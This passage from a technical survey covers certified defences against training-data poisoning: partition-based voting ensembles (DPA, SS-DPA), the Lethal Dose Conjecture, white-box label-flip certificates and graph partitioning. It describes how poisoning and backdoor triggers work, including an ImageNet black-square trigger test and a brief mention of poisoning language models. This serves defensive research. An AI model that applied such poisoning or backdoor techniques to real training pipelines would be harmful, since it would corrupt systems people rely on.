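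## Choosing the number of partitions and training accurate models on little data

The defender must choose the number of partitions, k, before training any models. A larger k raises the maximum certified radius but leaves less data for each model. The models may then become so inaccurate that their votes spread across classes and the certified radius shrinks.

### When more partitions help

Ignoring ties, the certified radius is k·g/2, where k is the number of partitions and g is the winning class's lead as a share of the votes. Multiplying k by five therefore enlarges the radius only if g falls by less than a factor of five. In Levine and Feizi's experiments on CIFAR-10, g fell by more than that, so the radius shrank.

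| k | Images per partition | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Highest possible radius | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 25 | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 125 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | 500 | none |

With 50 models, a radius of 9 requires a lead of at least 18 votes, or 36% of the total, while with 250 models, a radius of 5 requires a lead of only 10 votes, or 4%. With 1,000 models there is no median radius, because the vote is wrong on more than half of the test images.

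On MNIST, increasing the number of partitions k from 1,200 to 3,000 raised the median radius from 448 to 509, even though the accuracy of a single model fell from 77% to 50%. The radius rose because k grew by a factor of 2.5, while the lead at the median shrank by a factor of only 2.2, from about 75% of the votes to 34%.

The best number of partitions also depends on the poison budget. At a budget of 20, DPA certified 34.01% of CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions but only 19.36% with 50, because the required lead falls from 80% of the votes to 16% with the larger ensemble. A defender who expects 20 insertions is better off with 250 partitions, but loses about 15 points of accuracy when nobody attacks.

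### Learning from images without their labels

Levine and Feizi's second method, Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), avoids most of this loss of accuracy when the attacker can only change labels, because every model can then learn from all the images.

1. A network learns features from the whole training set without looking at the labels. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Levine and Feizi used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. For MNIST they used RotNet, which learns by predicting how far an image has been turned.
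2. The defender sorts the images by their pixel values and deals them out to the k partitions in turn, like cards. In DPA a single deletion could upset this order, but here the attacker can't delete anything. A flipped label leaves its image in place, so it affects one partition.
3. The defender trains one classifier on the labels in each partition. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, this is just a linear classifier on top of the shared features.
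4. The classifiers vote. DPA's formula gives the radius, now counted in label flips, provided that no image occurs twice in the training set.

The results on CIFAR-10 are very different from DPA's.

| k | Labels per partition | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
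| 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

With about five labels per class, a single model is right 76% of the time, compared with 23% for a DPA model trained on 50 images. The median radius is at its ceiling for k = 50 and one below it for k = 250, so the defender gives up almost nothing for a larger radius up to k = 250. The best earlier certificate against label flips had a median of 175. On the traffic signs, SS-DPA with 400 partitions reached a median of 176 flips and 95.80% accuracy.

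For telling 1s from 7s, a specialised version classified 95.5% of the images correctly and certified all of those against 5,952 label flips among 13,007 labels. That is close to half of the labels, and flipping more than half would leave more wrong labels than right ones.

The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can insert or alter even one image, because the shared features then depend on that image. SS-DPA would suit a company that takes its own photographs and pays outsiders to label them, but not a spam filter that learns from strangers' emails.

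### Other shared knowledge and what has to be clean

Using pretrained features, as Jia and colleagues did with bagging, means assuming instead that someone else's data is clean. If the feature network is fixed in advance, the certificate can again cover inserted, deleted and altered training examples, but not poison in the network's own training data. Such poisoning is a realistic worry. *FCert* (2024), a certified defence for classifiers that learn from a few examples, cites two published attacks on contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes SimCLR, and one of these attacks poisons the unlabelled pre-training data.

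Data augmentation requires less trust. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* obtained its larger radii with transformations from AutoAugment, which finds them by an automatic search on a dataset. If a defender ran that search on poisoned data, one example could influence every model. The defender can avoid this by using a list of transformations found on another dataset. On CIFAR-10, a list developed for ImageNet roughly doubled the tolerance, as did the list developed for CIFAR-10 itself. The improved models also trained for 600 passes over their data instead of 200, with smaller batches, so augmentation may not account for the whole gain.

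Features designed by hand, such as the directions of edges in an image, need no clean data, though they are usually less accurate. On graphs, another way to train with few labels is self-training, in which a model adds some of its own predictions to its training labels.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

All these remedies reduce n, the number of clean examples a model needs. According to the Lethal Dose Conjecture (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), a defence with N training examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones.

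The formal version concerns one input at a time. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives the input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can reduce any learner trained on N examples to random guessing on that input by inserting or deleting, on average, only some constant times N/n examples. Since n can differ between inputs, so can the lethal dose. For example, a handwritten 1 is easier to learn than an 8, so more poisoned examples should be needed to make a learner fail on it.

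The conjecture covers only learners that get the meaning of the labels from their training data. If "cat" and "dog" were swapped throughout the training set, such a learner's predictions would swap too. This condition excludes classifiers that ignore their training data and always answer "cat".

Wang, Levine and Feizi give proofs for three artificial tasks.

Suppose a task is pure memorisation, with 1,000 equally likely inputs whose labels are unrelated. A learner must see an input to know its label, so it needs on the order of 1,000 examples. In a training set of 50,000, each input appears about 50 times. If an attacker deletes every copy of one input, any learner can only guess its label. This takes about N/n = 50 deletions, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of examples a learner needs.

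With perfect features, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn each group's label. For C equally common classes, this takes on the order of C examples, and poisoning about N/C of the N training examples is enough to defeat any learner. SS-DPA comes close to this case when distinguishing 1s from 7s, which is why so many flipped labels did so little harm.

**Bell-shaped classes.** Each of C classes forms a round cloud of points around an unknown centre. Let Δ, between 0 and 1, measure how clearly the input is nearer to one centre than to the next. A learner needs at least on the order of C/Δ examples, and an attacker needs at most on the order of NΔ/C.

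In the last case, the proof gives only a minimum for n. If the best learner needs more examples than that, the attack uses more than N/n poisons and doesn't confirm the conjecture. Noisy labels can create such a gap. Suppose 51% of the examples of some input carry one label and 49% the other. Picking the more common label with 90% reliability takes about 4,100 examples, so for N = 50,000, N/n is about 12. But in a set of 50,000 such examples, the more common label leads by about 1,000, so an attacker would have to insert about 1,000 poisons, or some 80 times N/n, to produce a tie in a simple majority count. The conjecture can hold in this example only if its constant is allowed to depend on the noise.

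DPA benefits from better learners whether or not the conjecture is true, because its radius is about g·N/(2n), where N is the number of training examples, n is the number in each partition, and g is the winning class's lead over the runner-up as a fraction of the votes.

The conjecture applies only to attacks on a chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) warns that applying it to attacks on overall accuracy may overestimate the attacker's power, since the same poison has to work on many test inputs. Collective certificates also benefit from this restriction on the attacker.

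### Results from learning theory

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) studied how the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate grows with the size of the training set in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*. Their learner, inspired by DPA, takes a vote among models trained on disjoint partitions. If the attacker can replace b of N examples without reordering them, the learner uses k = √(b·N) partitions. With a million examples and b = 100, this makes 10,000 partitions of 100 examples each, and the attacker can affect at most 1% of the partitions. As N grows, the partitions get larger and the share the attacker can affect gets smaller, as long as b grows more slowly than N. Gao and colleagues prove that this gives certified learning for any task that is learnable without an attack.

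The formula is a poor guide for datasets of ordinary size. For CIFAR-10 with nine replaced images, it gives 671 partitions of about 75 images each. In DPA's results, the vote classified 56% of test images correctly with 250 partitions and 45% with 1,000.

But if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small, collecting more data may not stop the attack. Gao and colleagues describe two parallel circles of points, one for each class, separated by a flat plane. To attack one point, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane fits the new labels perfectly, so the learner can't distinguish the poisoned data from clean data whose true boundary is the tilted plane. Any learner that becomes arbitrarily accurate on clean data as the data grows will therefore get nearly every attacked point wrong.

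A learner can avoid this by giving up some accuracy. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) use about seven partitions for every example the attacker can replace, so the attacker can affect at most about a seventh of the votes. If the attacker can replace 0.1% of the data, each partition has about 143 examples, whether the full dataset has fifty thousand or fifty million. More data therefore adds models to the vote without making each model more accurate.

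If an attacker controls a share η of the data, the error is at most a constant times d·η, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family of rules can label in every possible way. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor on the hardest data. This matches the scaling in the Lethal Dose Conjecture, because learning to an error of ε without an attack takes on the order of d/ε examples. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, so neither result determines how many partitions a real ensemble should have.

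These bounds assume that some rule in the family is always right. With noisy labels, the unavoidable damage is larger. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best achievable extra error is on the order of √(d·η), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1 and one poisoned example in 10,000, that is on the order of 1% instead of 0.01%. Only a learner that makes some choices at random can reach this rate, because an attacker can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 1 on some data. DPA is deterministic, and although its certificate remains valid on such data, the votes can be so close that the certified radius is near zero.

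### A test on ImageNet

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on ImageNet, a much harder task than those in the earlier studies. The training set has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes, which they reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. For comparison, they trained a single ResNet-50, a standard image network, at double its usual width.

| | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Correct class among the top 100 | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
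|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, all data | 52.53% | – | 97.03% | 5.3 hours | 14.8 s |
| DPA, k = 3 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 92.70% | 3.7 hours | 28.9 s |
| DPA, k = 4 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 91.95% | 3.3 hours | 32.1 s |
| DPA, k = 7 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 88.72% | 3.0 hours | 47.2 s |
| DPA, k = 9 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 86.85% | 2.9 hours | 58.9 s |
| DPA, k = 16 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 83.17% | 2.9 hours | 119.4 s |

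Even three partitions reduced accuracy by nearly 17 points, and the ensemble could certify predictions against at most one insertion or deletion. With 16 partitions, it could certify against at most eight, but it classified fewer than one in five images correctly. Accuracy fell much less on the easier task of including the correct class in a list of 100.

The models in the ensembles were also narrower than the single network, but this explains little of the loss. A network of the width used for k = 4 reached 50.72% accuracy when trained on all the data and 24.02% when trained on a quarter of it. Shorter training may explain more. If every model made 20 passes over its own partition, as the training times suggest, those with less data took fewer training steps. Longer training might have recovered some of the accuracy.

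Wang and Feizi conclude that voting can't make up for weak models in practice, even though in theory it can when the models' errors are independent. They suggest limiting k to the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples one model needs to come close to the desired accuracy. A defender can find how many examples a model needs by training a few single models on small fractions of the data.

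They also attacked the ensembles by putting a black square in the centre of randomly chosen training images and relabelling these images as class 0. They then counted how many test images with the same square the ensembles assigned to class 0.

| Trigger and number of poisoned images | Single network | DPA, k = 4 | DPA, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels, 32 images | 70.27% | 56.86% | 22.51% |
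| 16 × 16 pixels, 128 images | 95.04% | 92.21% | 83.50% |
| 16 × 16 pixels, 384 images | 98.27% | 96.45% | 97.25% |
| 1 pixel, 1,281 images | 67.36% | 4.48% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel, 3,843 images | 80.89% | 66.90% | 2.13% |

The ensembles resisted far more poison than any certificate covers, at least when the trigger was faint. Spreading 1,281 poisoned images over 16 partitions leaves about 80 in each. Each partition has the same share of poison as the full dataset, but the backdoor failed with the smaller number. Wang and Feizi call this poisoning overfitting, meaning that the model memorises a few poisoned images without learning the general rule behind them. Souly and colleagues' results on language models fit this pattern.

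Partitioning would bring no such benefit against an attack whose success depended only on the fraction of the training data that was poisoned. The large-square attack was close to this type once there were 384 poisoned images, and the ensembles then did not do meaningfully better than a single network.

### Training cost and inference cost

Splitting the data need not increase total training time much, because k models each trained on 1/k of the data together process the same number of examples as one model trained on all of it. In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 experiments, total training time rose from 75 minutes for 50 models to about 2.4 hours for 250 and five hours for 1,000. Each model has some fixed overhead, which adds up across many models.

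On ImageNet, total training time even fell, because Wang and Feizi made the networks narrower as k grew. The computation in most layers is proportional to the square of their width, so dividing the width by √k divides each network's computation by about k. In principle, k of these networks together need as much computation as the original.

Inference compute is harder to limit. It is proportional to k if the networks stay the same size. Even with narrower networks, 16 models took eight times as long as the single network, or nearly six times as long when they processed images in larger batches. The final layer, which scores the 1,000 classes, shrinks only in proportion to the width, so it takes up a larger share of the time as the networks get narrower. This should matter less for tasks with fewer classes.

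Sharing features among the models largely avoids the delay of running k full networks. SS-DPA on CIFAR-10 runs the feature network once for each image, then applies k linear classifiers, which are very fast. For language models, Ghitu and Wicker found that fine-tuning only part of each model cuts the delay substantially but weakens the guarantees.

### From a required budget to a value of k

Suppose a company has 120,000 training emails and wants its spam filter to withstand 60 inserted emails, so the radius r is 60. The same radius would cover 30 rewritten emails.

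1. **Find the smallest possible k.** The radius can't exceed k/2, so k has to be at least 120. At that value only unanimous votes count, so the useful range starts higher.
2. **Measure how accuracy depends on the amount of data.** For each candidate k, the company trains perhaps ten models on 120,000/k emails each and averages their error rates. It should use a separate set of trusted emails for this, because the theorem treats k as fixed, and an attacker who can influence the choice of k is outside the proof.
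3. **Estimate the certified accuracy.** An email is certified correct if fewer than k/2 − r models misjudge it. With k = 400, that is 140 models, or 35%. If the average model misjudges 8% of emails, then at most 8/35, or 23%, of the emails can have that many wrong votes. At least 77% are therefore certified.
4. **Train the full ensemble** for the most promising values of k, compute the actual certified accuracy at r = 60, and check that the filter is fast enough.

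The error rates in this table are invented, but the last column follows from them.

| k | Emails per model | Average error of one model | Share of wrong votes that prevents certification | Certified accuracy at r = 60 is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 600 | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| 400 | 300 | 8% | 35% | 77% |
| 800 | 150 | 16% | 42.5% | 62% |
| 1,600 | 75 | 30% | 46.25% | 35% |

The company would start with k = 400 and perhaps try 300 as well. Wang and Feizi's rule also gives k = 400 if an error of 8% is acceptable, since 120,000 / 300 = 400.

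The estimate in step 3 assumes that the wrong votes are spread across test examples in the most harmful way, so it is useful only when individual models are fairly accurate. For DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, it would guarantee only 13% accuracy without any poison, while the measured accuracy was 70%. With weak models, the company has to train full ensembles to compare values of k.

If the company needed to withstand 200 insertions, the highest estimate in the table would be 36%, for k = 800, and the estimate for k = 1,600 would be 20%. To certify more emails, the company would need a better learner. Suppose pretrained text features reduced the error of a model trained on 75 emails from 30% to 8%. With k = 1,600, at least 79% of emails would then be certified against 200 insertions, as long as nobody had poisoned the pretraining data.

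A defender who knows how the models react to poison does not always need more partitions. For label flips, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* reports cases in which 10 partitions with this white-box knowledge gave stronger guarantees than 1,000.

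## Using knowledge of how each model reacts to poison

A black-box certificate counts a model's vote as lost as soon as the attacker changes one example in the model's training data. With 10 partitions, the radius therefore can't exceed 5, even if each model learned from 5,000 labels and it would take dozens of wrong ones to change its answer. With a single partition, the certificate guarantees nothing, as *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* points out. A defender who can prove how much poison each model withstands can get a much larger radius from the same ensemble.

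### Why black-box certificates assume the worst

Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker fully controls any model whose training data has changed, because the certificate does not depend on the type of model.

This pessimism also makes the certificate valid for every learning algorithm. An algorithm could, for example, reverse all its answers whenever its training data contains an odd number of spam emails, so that one inserted spam email would change every prediction. A vote among such models still has a valid DPA certificate, because the proof doesn't depend on how a changed model behaves. The generalised theorem in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* likewise requires only that training be deterministic.

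A defender who knows only the votes and each model's training examples has to allow for such models. Finite Aggregation and *Run-Off Election* (2023) use the votes in more detail than DPA does, but they also allow for such models.

*Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, Ooi's thesis at Imperial College London, extends collective certificates to the run-off. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions and a budget of 20, certifying the test images in batches of 200 raised the run-off's certified accuracy from 21.36% to 29.05%. It reached 33.90% when each partition's vote came from the averaged scores of 16 models. All these results still assume that an attacker controls any model whose training data they alter.

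### Putting a price on each vote

In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues present EnsembleCert, which drops that assumption for attackers who flip labels. For a given input, the defender first finds the smallest number of label flips in each model's partition that would turn its vote to a particular class. The defender then finds the set of vote changes that would change the result with the fewest flips in total.

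Suppose five spam filter models vote 4 to 1 for "legitimate".

| Model | Vote | Label flips needed to turn it to "spam" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | legitimate | 3 |
| 2 | legitimate | 5 |
| 3 | legitimate | 2 |
| 4 | legitimate | 6 |
| 5 | spam | 0 |

The attacker has to change two votes. The black-box certificate assumes that one flip is enough to change each, so its radius is 1. The two votes that are easiest to change are model 3's, which takes two flips, and model 1's, which takes three. The attacker therefore needs at least five flips, so the white-box radius is 4.

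Because the partitions are disjoint, a flipped label in model 3's partition does not affect model 1, so the numbers of poisoned examples needed to change each model's vote can be added. If one poisoned example were enough for every model, the calculation would give the black-box radius, so the white-box radius is never smaller for the same ensemble.

With two classes, the defender only has to sort the numbers of flips needed to change each model's vote and add up the smallest ones. A third class makes this harder, because a model may need fewer flips to switch to it than to the main rival. Suppose the program sorts mail into spam, personal and newsletters, and ties go to spam. Four models vote "personal" and one votes "spam", and switching each model to "spam" takes as many flips as before. Model 2 would switch to "newsletters" after a single flip, while any other model would need at least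 four. The attacker can turn model 3 to "spam" with two flips and model 2 to "newsletters" with one. The vote is then 2 for "personal", 2 for "spam" and 1 for "newsletters", and spam wins the tie. This attack takes three flips, so the radius is only 2.

### From every possible vote to a knapsack problem

Ten models and ten classes allow 10^10 combinations of votes, so checking each one soon becomes impossible. Mohgaonkar and colleagues first simplify the problem by finding the smallest amount of poisoning that would move one rival class past the current winner, ignoring the other classes. They repeat this for each rival and take the smallest amount.

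Ignoring the other classes is safe. If an attack meant to make "spam" win puts "newsletters" in first place instead, then "newsletters" has also overtaken the old winner with the same number of poisoned examples. The separate calculation for "newsletters" will find that number or a lower one.

For each rival, the attacker now has at most three options per model: leave its vote unchanged, switch it to the rival or, if the vote was for the winner, switch it to whichever other class requires the least poison. Each option reduces the winner's lead by 0, 1 or 2, counted as in DPA.

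Picking one option per model to erase the lead with the least total poison is a version of the multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which someone packs a bag with one item from each of several groups. Knapsack problems can take very long to solve when the weights are large, but here the weights are only 0, 1 and 2, and the lead is at most the number of models, k.

The defender can go through the models one at a time and keep a table of the fewest flips needed for each possible reduction of the lead. With k partitions, this takes on the order of k² steps per rival class, or around ten million steps per test input for 1,000 partitions and ten classes.

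The defender can compute a valid certificate without knowing exactly how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote. If a proof shows only that changing a vote takes at least 3 flips, using 3 in the calculation can make the certified radius too small but never too large.

### Finding the prices

Finding how many poisoned examples it takes to change each model's vote is harder than adding those numbers up. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the fewest label flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives a chosen input the attacker's label. Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, even with two classes. The number can also be very small. In one set of handwritten digits, changing two labels among thousands was enough to get a 0 classified as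 a 4.

Gupta and colleagues also split the data into parts, but only to make the calculation feasible. One classifier that fits the whole dataset must fit every part, so they can add up the poison needed for each part to get a lower bound on the total. In a vote, the attacker only needs to poison a majority of the models, and can choose the ones that need the least poison.

Computing how much poison it takes to change a model's vote is hard in general, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues choose models that make it easier. Their method, ScaLabelCert, uses a known link between very wide neural networks and kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. Here similarity is measured by the neural tangent kernel, which is roughly how much a training step on one input would change the network's output on another. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the trained network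 makes the same predictions as a kernel method with this measure, either a support vector machine or kernel regression, depending on the training loss.

A support vector machine gives each training example a weight. To classify an input, it adds up the training labels, each multiplied by its example's weight and similarity to the input. The weights normally depend on all the labels, so flipping one label can change every weight. LabelCert, an earlier exact certificate, had to account for how retraining changes the weights, which limited it to a few hundred training examples.

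The weights don't depend on the labels if C, the penalty for training errors, is small enough. C must be at most 1 divided by the largest total similarity (ignoring minus signs) of any training example to the whole training set. Every example then gets the weight C, so each label makes a contribution of fixed size to the prediction, and flipping the label reverses the sign of that contribution.

Suppose five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1 to the answer "legitimate", for a total of 10. Flipping a label subtracts twice its contribution from the total, so to make the total negative, the attacker has to flip labels whose contributions add up to more than 5. Flipping the labels with the largest contributions first takes the fewest flips. The largest contribution is 4 and the two largest add up to 7, so the attacker needs two flips to change this model's vote.

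A model of this kind is itself a weighted vote among the training labels. Kernel regression works the same way with different weights, which are computed without using the labels. They depend on the training images, the test image and λ, a setting that controls how strongly the method smooths over individual labels.

With more than two classes, the least poison needed to turn a model to one particular class is again hard to compute exactly, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound. Only the lower bound gives a certificate, but the two bounds led to nearly the same radii in their experiments, so using the lower bound lost little.

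### Networks of ordinary width

Real networks have layers of finite width, so their outputs differ somewhat from those of the kernel method. The known bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to (ln w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer, and holds with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Increasing the width from a thousand to a million makes the bound only about 16 times smaller. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so a defender can't use it to determine whether a particular network is wide enough.

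The certificate for a real network is therefore exact only in the limit. A defender can avoid this gap by using the kernel method itself as the classifier, because the calculation of how much poison it takes to change each model's vote applies directly to the kernel method.

For networks of ordinary width, EnsembleCert can use another method to bound how many flips it takes to change each model's answer. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried the method from *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024), which bounds the effect of poison on a model throughout its training. If it shows that a model keeps its answer after 5 flips, for example, then switching to any other answer takes at least 6. On CIFAR-10 with simple linear models and few partitions, these bounds raised certified accuracy substantially over the black-box certificate. The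 bounds are loose, though, and finding each one means repeating the method with more flips allowed each time. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) is another possible source of bounds for single models.

### Ten partitions against a thousand

Black-box certificates for label flips had relied on hundreds of partitions. A few partitions did better than many when the certificate used white-box calculations of how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote, and the models were strongly smoothed kernel regressions. Both medians in each row of this table come from EnsembleCert.

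| Dataset | Few partitions | Median radius (label flips) | Black-box maximum for few partitions | Many partitions | Median radius (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, λ = 100 | 10 | 219 | 5 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST, λ = 0.1 | 12 | 356 | 6 | 1,200 | 82 |

As the partitions get smaller, the white-box radius approaches the black-box radius. A model trained on only a few labels often changes its answer when one of them is flipped, so the worst-case assumption becomes accurate.

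The result also depends on λ. At λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the models fit individual labels so closely that flipping a few can change their predictions even when the partitions are large. The median radius then rises almost in proportion to the number of partitions, as one would expect from black-box counting. The trend reverses somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. With support vector machines, the median radius on CIFAR-10 stays roughly the same until the partitions are small enough for the two certificates to coincide.

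Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, a single support vector machine had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels, while a black-box certificate with 1,000 partitions can't certify any prediction beyond 500 flips. For telling 1s from 7s, a single kernel regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the budget where the best kernel regression ensemble, with 10 partitions, fell to zero. They did not try kernel regression without partitions on the full CIFAR-10 set because it needs the similarities between all pairs of the 50,000 images.

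A vote among models can be easier to poison than a single model. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted training labels, 700 of them "legitimate", and each model predicts the majority label in its training data, with ties going to "legitimate". An attacker must flip 201 labels to change the answer of a single model trained on all of them. If the labels are instead split into five partitions of 200, each with 140 "legitimate" labels, changing one model's answer takes 41 flips. Changing the vote takes only 123, because the attacker needs just three of the five models and can ignore the other two partitions.

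More partitions don't always make this worse. With 1,000 partitions of one label each, the attacker again needs 201 flips, so the black-box radius of 200 is exact.

### When each model has less data

Ooi found a similar pattern with models certified by Sosnin and colleagues' method, on an artificial task with two half-moon-shaped classes. The attacker could poison 20 training points, and the certificates covered the test area as a whole, whether or not the predictions were right.

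| Number of models | Certified share, 50,000 training points in total | Certified share, 10,000 training points per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 87% |
| 10 | 82% | 89% |

Adding models reduced the certified share when the total amount of data was fixed, but increased it when each new model was trained on its own 10,000 points. The reduction therefore comes from giving each model less data, which weakens what the defender can prove about it. The bounds for single models are loose, so some of this weakness may come from the proofs rather than the models.

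In a larger run with 50,000 points in total, certified accuracy fell as the number of models grew to about 20, then rose. With up to 20 models, an attacker with 20 poisoned points can put one in every model's training data, so only the models' own resistance protects the vote. Larger ensembles always have some models with no poisoned data. The ensemble had higher certified accuracy than the single model only with 65 or more models, when each could provably withstand only about one poisoned point.

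### How strong is the case against many partitions?

Mohgaonkar and colleagues conclude that their findings cast doubt on using very large numbers of partitions. The evidence is good for their own base models, because their bounds are close to exact. The drop from 219 to 173 flips therefore reflects a real weakness of the larger ensemble and not just a looser bound.

But 219 is well below the median of 392 flips that Levine and Feizi reported for CIFAR-10 in 2021, using 1,000 partitions and a black-box certificate. Both papers use the same pretrained image features, so the difference comes mainly from the classifiers on top. Strongly smoothed kernel regression seems to be a poor choice when each model has only 50 labels. The comparison between 10 and 1,000 partitions therefore shows which number works better for that method, but not that 10 partitions beat the best ensemble of 1,000.

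The two medians also have different definitions. Levine and Feizi's counts all test images, while the 219 is the budget at which half of the *correctly classified* images are certified. If a model classifies 90% of the images correctly, this second median is reached when certified accuracy is 45%, so it can only be equal or higher. Converting the 219 to Levine and Feizi's definition would not close the gap and might widen it. (A conference poster on the same work, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Against Label Poisoning* (2026), defines the median over all test samples instead.)

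The results for single models are harder to dismiss because they include poisoning budgets too large for any black-box certificate with 1,000 partitions to cover. They don't contradict *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, whose constant factor allows a single model to withstand twice as many flips.

The larger limitation is that these image results, like SS-DPA's, hold only if the attacker can't insert or alter images. Altering an image would also change the kernel weights that make it easy to calculate how much poison it takes to change each model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that the knapsack step could also handle attackers who slightly alter training images, if the defender knew how many altered images it takes to change each model's vote. Finding those numbers efficiently is still an open problem.

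A defender who only has to guard against label flips could use the method now, if they can accept kernel classifiers and slower certification. Computing a black-box radius takes one subtraction and one division after the votes are counted, but on CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert took about 5 seconds per test image with 50 partitions and nearly 2 minutes with 500. For 10,000 test images, that is about 14 hours with 50 partitions and up to two weeks with 500, although several machines could share the work.

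## Certifying graphs, prediction sets and generated text

The certificates described so far cover a classifier that learns from separate examples and gives each input one label. But a program that sorts scientific papers by subject may also learn from the citations between them, an image classifier may return several possible labels, and a chatbot writes whole sentences. Voting can protect these systems too, but the defender has to divide the data or count the votes differently.

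### Dividing a graph

A graph consists of nodes linked by edges, such as papers linked by citations. In a citation graph, a graph neural network (GNN) classifies each paper from its own features, such as the words it contains, and those of its neighbours. Usually only some papers have labels, and the network learns to label the rest of the same graph. An attacker who adds a fake citation therefore changes both the training data and the input.

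In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues separate the data into objects the defender trusts and objects the attacker may change. Every model gets all the trusted objects and one partition of the others. DPA's proof still holds for linked papers, as long as an object's partition doesn't depend on any other object the attacker could change.

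This rule is easy to break in a graph. If the defender assigned each citation according to how many citations the two papers have, one fake citation would raise a paper's count and could move all its other citations to new partitions. Gosch and colleagues instead hash the features of the two papers that the citation connects. They hash the pair in both orders and add the results, so it doesn't matter which paper comes first. For a label, they hash the features of the paper it belongs to.

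| The attacker can change | Every model gets | The partitions divide |
|---|---|---|
| labels | all features and edges | the labels |
| edges | all features and labels | the edges |
| labels and edges | all features | the labels and the edges |

The features have to be clean, because they determine the partitions and every model learns from them. Adding an edge, removing an edge or flipping a label counts as one change, and redirecting an edge counts as two. If an attacker can change both labels and edges, the defender adds up the changes and compares the total with DPA's usual radius.

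### Too few labels and too few links

The proof also holds for graphs, but accuracy drops sharply. Cora-ML, a standard citation graph, has 2,810 papers in seven subjects, and 843 of the papers had labels for training. With 80 partitions, each model got about ten labels. A vote among graph convolutional networks (GCNs, a common type of GNN) classified only about 40% of the test papers correctly, compared with 78.77% for a single GCN trained on the full training set. With 100 partitions, accuracy fell to just over 20%.

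Dividing the edges causes a different problem. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so with 50 partitions each model sees about 160. These can connect at most 320 papers, leaving about 2,500 with no neighbours, and a GNN can use only the words in those papers.

A defender willing to rely on the words alone doesn't need a vote. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that ignores the edges, reached 74.02% accuracy on Cora-ML, and fake citations can't affect it. With more than about 30 partitions, the vote among GCNs was less accurate than the MLP even without an attack. A certificate against changed edges is therefore useful only where its certified accuracy is higher than the MLP's accuracy.

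*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to divide a graph into subgraphs. The first assigns each edge to a subgraph separately. The second keeps all of a node's outgoing edges together, so a fake node can pass information to its neighbours in only one subgraph, however many edges it has. With 50 subgraphs, the certificates covered up to 25 changes.

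Li and colleagues also certified classifiers that give one label to a whole graph, such as a protein. On one protein dataset, dividing by edges certified 26.0% of the test graphs as correct against ten changed edges, dividing by nodes certified 10.2%, and bagging certified none.

Gosch and colleagues reran the version that divides by nodes, using 60 partitions to classify single nodes. Its certified accuracy was below the MLP's accuracy on every dataset they tried. They also object that its guarantee against altered features doesn't hold for this task, since every node is in all the subgraphs. The objection seems right, because an attacker who rewrites the words of a labelled paper changes the training data of every model.

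### Filling in the gaps by self-training

Gosch and colleagues' method, ST-GPA (Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation), uses self-training to make the partitions more informative. Against label flips, it operates within each partition.

1. The few known labels spread along the edges. Each paper repeatedly receives part of its neighbours' scores for each subject, and labelled papers also keep receiving their own label. The 50 highest-scoring papers in each subject get that subject as a provisional label.
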